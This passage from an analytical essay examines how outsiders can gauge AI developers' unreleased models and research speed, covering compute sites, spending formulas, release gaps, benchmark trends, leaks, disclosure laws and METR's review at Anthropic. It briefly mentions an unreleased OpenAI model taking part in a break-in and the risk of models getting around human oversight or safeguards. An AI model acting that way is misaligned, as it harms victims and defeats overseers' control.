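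The sites of 2026 are much larger. Epoch AI puts Abilene at 824 MW, enough for about 394,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at 2.09 kW each. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so a site full of them would equal about a million H100s, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 1.02 million. In 90 days, at the same utilisation, they could do about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 14 times the first site's total, mostly because Abilene has more than eight times the power, though its chips also do about 1.7 times as much work per watt.

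The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Abilene could do that much in 17 days. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their totals, so other runs may have been larger.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how loose the Abilene figure is:

| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips use less precise 8-bit numbers, which nearly doubles their speed | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
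| Utilisation is 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| The run lasts 180 days | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| The run gets a fifth of the site | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI thinks most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the second row may be the better estimate. A permit may also give the power for the whole facility, including cooling, in which case a 100 MW site would support only 51,000 to 60,000 H100s.

All these figures are upper limits on what a site could do, and the last row matters most. From outside, a building training one very large model looks much like a building answering customers' questions. The limit still helps forecasters, who can see it rising in advance. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest sites take up to two years to build.

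### What is left for research

A developer with a great deal of compute may be using most of it to serve customers. To judge how fast its research could be moving, an outsider should subtract the compute that customers use:

*R* = *C* − (1 − *g*) × *V*

*R* is what remains for research, *C* is total spending on compute, *V* is revenue and *g* is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The formula treats that whole cost as compute, although some of it pays for other things.

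Epoch AI estimated from press reports that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training, and serving customers cost about $2.7 billion, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI also used reported figures to estimate that OpenAI split its compute spending roughly equally between research and serving customers that year.

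In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus ahead of its share sale, and outsiders no longer had to rely on leaks for the totals. In the third quarter its revenue was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. Revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure, according to the investment research firm Sacra, which makes that spending about $9.8 billion. The missing input is the gross margin. Epoch AI has used a range of 40% to 80% for Anthropic, and the remainder changes enormously across it:

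| Gross margin | Cost of serving customers | Left for research | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | $9.7 billion | About zero | About 0% |
| 50% | $8.4 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $6.7 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 70% | $5.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 48% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 66% |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the margin. Each percentage point changes the remainder by $168 million, while a 5% error in total compute spending would change it by only $0.5 billion, as much as three points of margin. The table starts at 42% because at a lower margin Anthropic would have spent more on serving customers than on all its compute.

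Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion. By the same reasoning, this gives a slightly better floor of 52% for that quarter's margin. If the margin had stayed at 52% in the third quarter, at least $1.7 billion would have been left for research. But it may well have fallen, because Anthropic said that $5 billion of expensive short-term compute had pushed up its third-quarter costs.

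The estimate has also become less reliable because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. A ten-point error in the margin would have changed the remainder by 7% of compute spending in 2025 and by 17% in the third quarter of 2026.

This can easily make research spending appear to surge when it has not. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute spending rose by 74% and its revenue by 45%. If the margin was 60% in both quarters, research spending tripled from about $1 billion to $3.1 billion, which would look like the start of a very large project. If the margin fell from 60% to 48%, research spending did not change. Expensive short-term rentals could have caused that fall, so the apparent increase is weak evidence of a new project.

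Converting dollars to chips adds another, smaller error. If Anthropic paid $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the $3.1 billion in the middle row would rent about 690,000 of them for the quarter. At $1.50 the number would be about 920,000, and at $2.50 about 550,000. Epoch AI used this price range for Anthropic in 2024, and rental prices have risen since.

Even a good estimate of the remainder would not reveal a hidden model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. Staff also use some of it to run AI agents. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. The split between serving customers and research can also shift during the day. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic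 schedules training around peak hours, which suggests that some of the same chips serve customers when demand is high and train models when it is low.

### What purchases leave out

Satellite images of a data centre don't show which developer is using it. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the price of the whole deal at up to $15 billion a year. Someone tracking Colossus 1 only by satellite would have kept attributing all its compute to SpaceXAI.

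Anthropic's compute is also widely scattered. Forlini lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among its suppliers, and describes software that divides its work between chips from four makers. Anthropic now plans to lease data centres dedicated to it, which may make its share easier to see. Other developers' compute could be just as scattered, even if they haven't published a prospectus disclosing it.

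Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Spending commitments can come years before use. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments in the prospectus at $542 billion to $567 billion, but $125 billion to $150 billion of that is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, so the total is a poor measure of present research.

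The most serious limit of this evidence is that it doesn't show algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each operation. Suppose two developers each have a million H100-equivalents, and one finds a way to train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. That developer can now train as if it had four million, but outsiders would see no new building, permit or delivery. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, so one such method would match a year of its expansion.

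Outsiders cannot measure these hidden gains, but prices give some idea of their size. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of language model performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. This is only a rough guide to efficiency, because faster chips, lower profits and smaller models also reduce prices, and prices reflect the cost of running models more than of training them. Even the lowest figure exceeds the yearly growth in any developer's chips, so it would be a mistake to attribute all progress to compute. Chip purchases do not even show whether efficiency has risen or fallen. A developer with a better method might buy fewer chips because it needs fewer, or more because each one is now worth more.

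### How small must a hidden site be?

Large American developers probably have little reason to hide a data centre, since they need permits, construction workers and investors. A government that had signed a treaty limiting AI might want to hide one, so researchers who study how to verify such treaties have asked how small a data centre must be to escape notice.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, although it fits into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

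The 10 MW figure rests on a single small study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The study is good evidence that outsiders can detect sites of 10 MW, but intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller ones. Electricity records are less useful at this size, because factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also draw steady power day and night, and a hidden data centre could generate its own.

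Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also use the sales figures to set an upper limit. Outsiders can't account for about a million H100-equivalents, so no hidden site should be larger than that. This limit is very loose, because a site that size would match Abilene and a government could hardly gather every missing chip in one place.

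The importance of a hidden site depends on what it could train. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about four and a half years to perform as many operations as were used to train Grok 4, while 100,000 would take five or six months. A site near the detection limit is therefore unlikely to produce a model at today's frontier with current methods. More efficient methods would make this more likely without making the building easier to see.

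Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several small sites, with around 5,000 chips each, could also carry out a large training run together. With H100s, each site would need about 7 MW, which is below the limit in Clymer's study, and 20 sites would have 100,000 chips in total. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch.

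Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods. They distinguish ruling out hidden data centres from checking what known ones are doing, and suggest whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies for both. The second task is the relevant one for a developer whose data centres are already known, and the people who work there know things about the training runs that satellite images can't show.

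## What do products, surprising results and leaks reveal?

A developer's chips limit what it can train, but only a model's output shows how good it is. Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps in-house, but they can learn something from the results the developer chooses to publish, changes in its public models, and employees who leak information.

### Proofs from unreleased models

In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The model proved that the equations for moving fluids can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training the model since 28 August. It began the attempt on 1 September, had the proof on 5 September and announced it on 8 September. It called the model "significantly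 more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which had reached its first customers days earlier.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company linked the results to the Navier–Stokes model and said it was working to release that model responsibly. Outsiders cannot date most of these proofs. Some papers have dates in their titles, but one is dated 7 October, the day after the release, so the dates probably mark each manuscript's last revision.

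Anthropic's main result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. On 10 August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then found a proof of the whole hypothesis with Claude late on Sunday 15 November. He messaged Anthropic's chief executive that night to ask about announcing it, and posted it on his website on Friday 20 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

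Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it announces, so the five-day lag is weak evidence of any other reason for the delay. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait longer.

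### Better model or more compute?

A developer that produces a famous proof may have a model far ahead of public ones, or it may just have spent more. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, and the work on that problem used roughly 130 billion output tokens (the pieces of words that models write). The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. A rich customer could have bought that much output from the public model, so this proof alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

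The October proofs are stronger evidence that OpenAI had a better model than the public ones. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription for individuals. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that compute very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 problems and solved or partly solved around 9% of them. If the failures took as much compute as the successes, each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many mathematicians could afford that, yet nobody had solved these problems with a public model.

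The number of problems tried matters as much here as in drug trials, because 372 successes out of 400 would mean something quite different from 372 out of 40,000. OpenAI published the number of problems it tried, but gave the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The three-hour average also does not cover one of the strongest results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said this result had not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that the result needed far more compute.

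Public models can also solve open problems. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026), the LuminaBench project used OpenAI's newest public model to settle 15 conjectures, with computer-checked proofs. So the October results are evidence of a gap because of the number and difficulty of the problems, not because a model solved open problems.

Some internal models are not ahead of public ones. When Claude agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, they used about six billion output tokens from an internal research model. Anthropic described that model as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", one of its public models. Outsiders who read about an "internal model" should therefore look for a comparison with a public one before they infer a gap.

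### How long the gaps have lasted

These dates, along with two older cases, give a small set of observed release gaps. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Developer's announcement | Comparable public model | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 26 weeks |
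| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026, with limits | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | At least about 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 12 weeks |
| Claude research version (Riemann proof) | 15 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 9 days |

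The Astra row starts on the day OpenAI first discussed the model's hacking abilities. The company must have had the model before then. In August it credited an internal version with results on long-standing problems, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The row ends in the week of 8 September, when Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the model's release.

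The last two rows end on 24 November because Mills still described both models as unreleased that day. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as a better and cheaper model for professional work, not as the model behind the proofs.

An average of only the finished gaps would probably be too low, because the unfinished ones are still growing. Anthropic's gap is the hardest to measure because the company also credited its August result to "an unreleased research version of Claude". If that was the same model, the gap was already 15 weeks by 24 November, but if it was an earlier one, the gap may be only days.

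GPT-4's gap is still the longest on record, so the table does not show that gaps are lengthening. It shows that a developer can announce a model quickly but release it slowly. OpenAI's mathematics model was hidden for only 11 days but went unreleased for months. Anthropic said on 22 May, as *Claude Mythos* notes, that it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks, and it did so 18 days later. OpenAI made a similar promise in October without giving a date, and seven weeks later it had not released the model.

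### Software flaws after Claude Mythos

A model that is very good at finding software flaws should leave a trace in public records, because companies publish the serious flaws they fix as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI counted the CVEs rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the highest monthly count was about 490. The count reached around 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July.

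The jump in vulnerability reports became visible only after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February, but the number of reports began to climb sharply in April, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. One reason for the delay is that finders normally keep a flaw private until the software's maker has fixed it. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic would not describe them. Anthropic also did not announce Project Glasswing until April.

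Even the later jump is a poor measure of the model's ability. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), which summarises a June analysis by Epoch AI. With that much money and attention, organisations would probably have found more flaws than before even with an older model. Epoch AI also warned that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise, and that the counts change as organisations add and rescore entries.

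Epoch AI's June analysis of whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It relied on the public counts to assess finding flaws, because the best models had already mastered every test Epoch AI had for that skill. Exploiting flaws could still be tested directly. In a simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real step change at exploiting flaws. The public counts don't reflect this ability, because a flaw gets one entry whether or not anyone has worked out how to exploit it.

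### Breaks in the trend of public scores

Public measures of AI progress put many models on one scale, so outsiders can see when progress speeds up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests into a single score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

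To look for a break, an outsider plots each record score against its release date and fits a line that may bend once:

*score* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t₀*)

Here *t* is the date, *b* is the old yearly rise, *t₀* is the date of the bend and *c* is the change in the yearly rise after it. If *c* is clearly above zero, progress has sped up. Choosing *t₀* takes care, because a person who tries many dates will eventually find one that fits by luck. With 20 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tries on the same data aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

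Recent scores appear to break from the earlier trend. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year. A line at that slope through GPT-5 would reach about 165 in early September and 167 or 168 in early November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, nearly six months ahead of the line. If developers had held back strong models and then released them, scores would jump once and return to the old slope, whereas if research had sped up, the slope would stay steeper. Outsiders will need several more releases to tell which happened, and a steeper slope could also come from more compute.

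Scores for released models trail those of the best internal models because the index includes only models that enough public tests cover, and developers do not always release their most capable models, as Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* acknowledges. That analysis estimated that models anyone can download were about four months behind the best commercial ones. If the leading developers also had better models 12 weeks from release, the real lag would be nearly seven months.

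The size of a release gap depends on the scale used to measure it. At 14 points a year, a 15-week gap like Mythos's equals four points on the index, which is less than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). At that rate, a model 15 weeks ahead could handle tasks almost twice as long.

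Public scores can also understate the released model's ability. When OpenAI compared its own model with Anthropic's, it pointed out that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, leave out nine tasks on which a weaker fallback model answered. And a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so a much better internal model could gain at most two points there.

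### Release dates, prices and speed

Release frequency is weak evidence of whether a developer is withholding research. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the main releases of seven developers, which came an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. There were 23 in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days. But a company that splits one improvement into three releases will appear to be moving three times as fast. A company can also release models often while its release gap widens. OpenAI brought out several models between September and November while keeping its mathematics model in-house. A long pause is ambiguous too, because the company may have a safety problem, a failed training run or a better use for its chips.

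Price changes are hard to interpret because different measures of price can give different results. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to a September report listed on researcher Luke Emberson's page at Epoch AI. At that rate, it would fall by nearly 40% over the ten weeks or so between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI cut the price per token by only 20%, which looks slower than the trend. But it also said that the new model scored higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, which looks much faster. OpenAI chose that test for its announcement, so the true figure for most work may lie in between.

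A small model that nearly matches a large one can be a sign that the developer has a stronger unreleased model, because developers train small models on the answers of larger ones. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. Sol may have been trained on an unreleased model's answers, but it may equally have been trained on Astra's, and better training data could also explain the result.

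A product's speed is even weaker evidence of withheld research. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed one set of computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, but that figure reflects an update to the software around the model as well. New chips or fewer customers can also make a service faster without any change to the model.

### Rumours and accidents

Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected insiders to leak milestones, and also mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. In September, OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes attempt after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own proof, and only then learned that they had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity,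 not Navier–Stokes itself.

The March leak of Claude Mythos was more exact because it was a document, a draft announcement written by Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the draft called the model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Because it was written as an announcement, the draft was better evidence that the model existed than of how powerful it was. Safety incidents can also expose unreleased models, as when OpenAI disclosed that one had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in in July.

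### What employees told Axios

The largest leak so far is the Axios report of 24 November 2026, in which more than two dozen people told Mills about far more powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described the argument over keeping future models internal and the companies' struggle to make their strongest models safe enough to release. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

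The report is strong evidence that these arguments took place, because so many people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute and neither company denied it in the replies that Axios printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining a recent model so that it could improve security.

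The two companies were already known to have stronger internal models, because both had credited proofs to them. A developer nearly always has a better model in testing than on sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also appear to have been used internally before release. Outsiders most need to know how large the gap between internal and released models is and whether it is growing. They can't learn either from the phrase "far more powerful", because the account includes no test score or date and does not distinguish between the two companies' models.

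The number of sources also makes the report look stronger than it is on this point. Suppose each person's word multiplies the odds of a very large gap, relative to an ordinary one, by 1.5. If 24 people had reached their views independently, together they would multiply the odds by about 17,000. If they had all formed their views from the same three internal demonstrations, they would multiply the odds by only about 3.4. Colleagues see the same demonstrations and repeat each other's impressions, so the true figure is probably much closer to 3.4.

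People who are worried are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report cannot show what share of staff agree with them. It cannot rule out exaggeration either, since employees who own shares may gain if investors think the company has something extraordinary that it hasn't released. But most of what these people said was unflattering to their employers, which makes that motive less likely. A dated test result for an unreleased model would be stronger evidence than another two dozen interviews, but employees could lose their jobs for sharing one and might take that risk only if the law protected them.

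## What can laws, audits and outside evaluators bring to light?

Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI company employees who report dangers. That law and several newer ones also require frontier developers to tell a government about the risks of models they use internally. But a company can meet these duties without revealing how good its internal models are or how fast its research is moving. The best public evidence on research speed came instead from METR, an outside evaluator, after Anthropic gave it access to the company's internal records for eleven weeks in 2026.

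### What developers must now disclose

California's law, SB 53, is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies that sign its code of practice agree to a detailed way of complying. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out the main duties:

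| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework | The public | Yes, but it does not define "extensive" internal use |
| | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The state | |
| RAISE Act | The same, but with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | The public and the state | Yes, with the same undefined term |
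| EU code | A safety framework, a report on each model put on the market, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | Partly, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market |

In a safety framework, a company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California and New York require the framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The quarterly summaries are confidential and need not include the test results behind them. A company could therefore probably comply while a new training method doubled the speed of its research, as long as it told the state how it had assessed the risk.

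The RAISE Act's penalties are small for the companies it covers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes.

Audits could add a check on what companies write. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards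 for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Outsiders will learn little unless the auditors can publish their findings.

Under stock-market rules, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that would matter to investors, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The company must discuss an internal model that could substantially affect its business, even though the rules do not mention such models.

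### How an internal model can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers borrowed their approach from the regulation of ordinary products, which can harm people only after a company sells them. AI models can cause harm while they are used only inside the company. Companies often use versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and may let them read private code or start training runs.

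They found unclear limits in all the rules they examined. If a company gives a model to 200 of its 5,000 employees, neither California's law nor New York's makes clear whether that counts as using it extensively. The EU has a narrow exemption for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a model that only does AI research might qualify. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, the government could enforce the rules only after a company had released a system externally.

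Assessments can also become outdated, because a company can keep changing an internal model without a release date to prompt a new one. The EU code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides which changes are material. In America, a model may improve a good deal between two quarterly summaries. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR has measured, models will be able to complete tasks about 1.8 times as long after three months.

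Regulators also cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. New York's register will list developers but not their internal systems, and California has no register. The bill in Congress would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would need to know which company to investigate. By contrast, the US government keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and the FDA receives a drug company's trial plans before testing begins.

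Kwon and Casper studied the wording of the rules in January 2026, so their paper shows what a company could avoid disclosing, but not whether any company has used these gaps.

### What a more useful disclosure would contain

Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of questions that developers should answer about their internal models. They include any model that does important work in the company's AI research or core systems, even if customers can use it too. They would start with four questions that they think would help outsiders a lot and cost companies little:

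- How do the abilities of the internal models differ from those of the public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?

The answer to the first question would describe the release gap. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have had to report Claude Mythos soon after giving it to staff, about a month before the leak.

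The longer list includes scores on tests of AI research ability, how much of the company's compute for running models goes to internal ones, and how long models work without human direction. This information would reveal more about hidden progress, but it would also be riskier to publish. If a company moved a lot of compute to internal models, rivals might respond by automating their own research faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this danger in their model of a race, where teams were less careful when they knew each other's positions. Naming the family a model belongs to could reveal a new pretraining run long before release. Details of safeguards could help hackers, or a misbehaving model, get around them. And a company that must publish its failures may look for them less carefully.

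Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying the release of some facts and giving the details privately to regulators or evaluators. For example, a company could publish the relative change in its compute instead of its number of chips. This would protect the company, but outsiders would have to trust whoever had seen the details.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They believe companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a written statement against them. That should discourage false statements, but a true statement can still give readers the wrong impression, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed.

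### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

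*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team neither received nor asked for access to the unreleased models. But the team had the models' scores and the date when most employees could first use each one, information that outsiders lack when they plot a trend from public releases.

Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

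The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the test questions vary in difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger.

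Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That statement left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, although nobody knows how far the improvement extends to open-ended work.

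### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic was improving at twice its old rate, AI would then explain 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would be improving at 1.2 times its old rate. METR stressed that this guess was very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

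AI had mostly helped by making each idea easier to test. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs of such contributions.

In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This does not contradict METR's estimate, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, tried to connect the two figures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in three steps:

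1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its training methods. Compute was not growing faster, so to double overall progress, efficiency must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast once the uncertainty about AI's share is included.
2. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the speed then requires four to nine times the labour.
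3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Ten is close to the employees' 12, but the match depends heavily on the second step. Cotra assumes that *a* = 0.5 in the formula from the section on hiring. If *a* is 0.7, labour would have to rise only 2.7 to 4.8 times. The poll is also weak evidence, because employees voted with emoji reactions and few people can accurately estimate how much longer their work would take without a tool.

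### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing evidence mattered. Anthropic removed estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these in a table without revealing their contents. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

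Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety rules, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's reason for removing material is convincing for some of the evidence. A rival that knew what was and wasn't slowing Anthropic's research could avoid months of wasted effort. The forecasts are less clearly useful to rivals, though they might reveal when the next model was due. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic removed only what its reason justified.

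### The August risk report in public and in private

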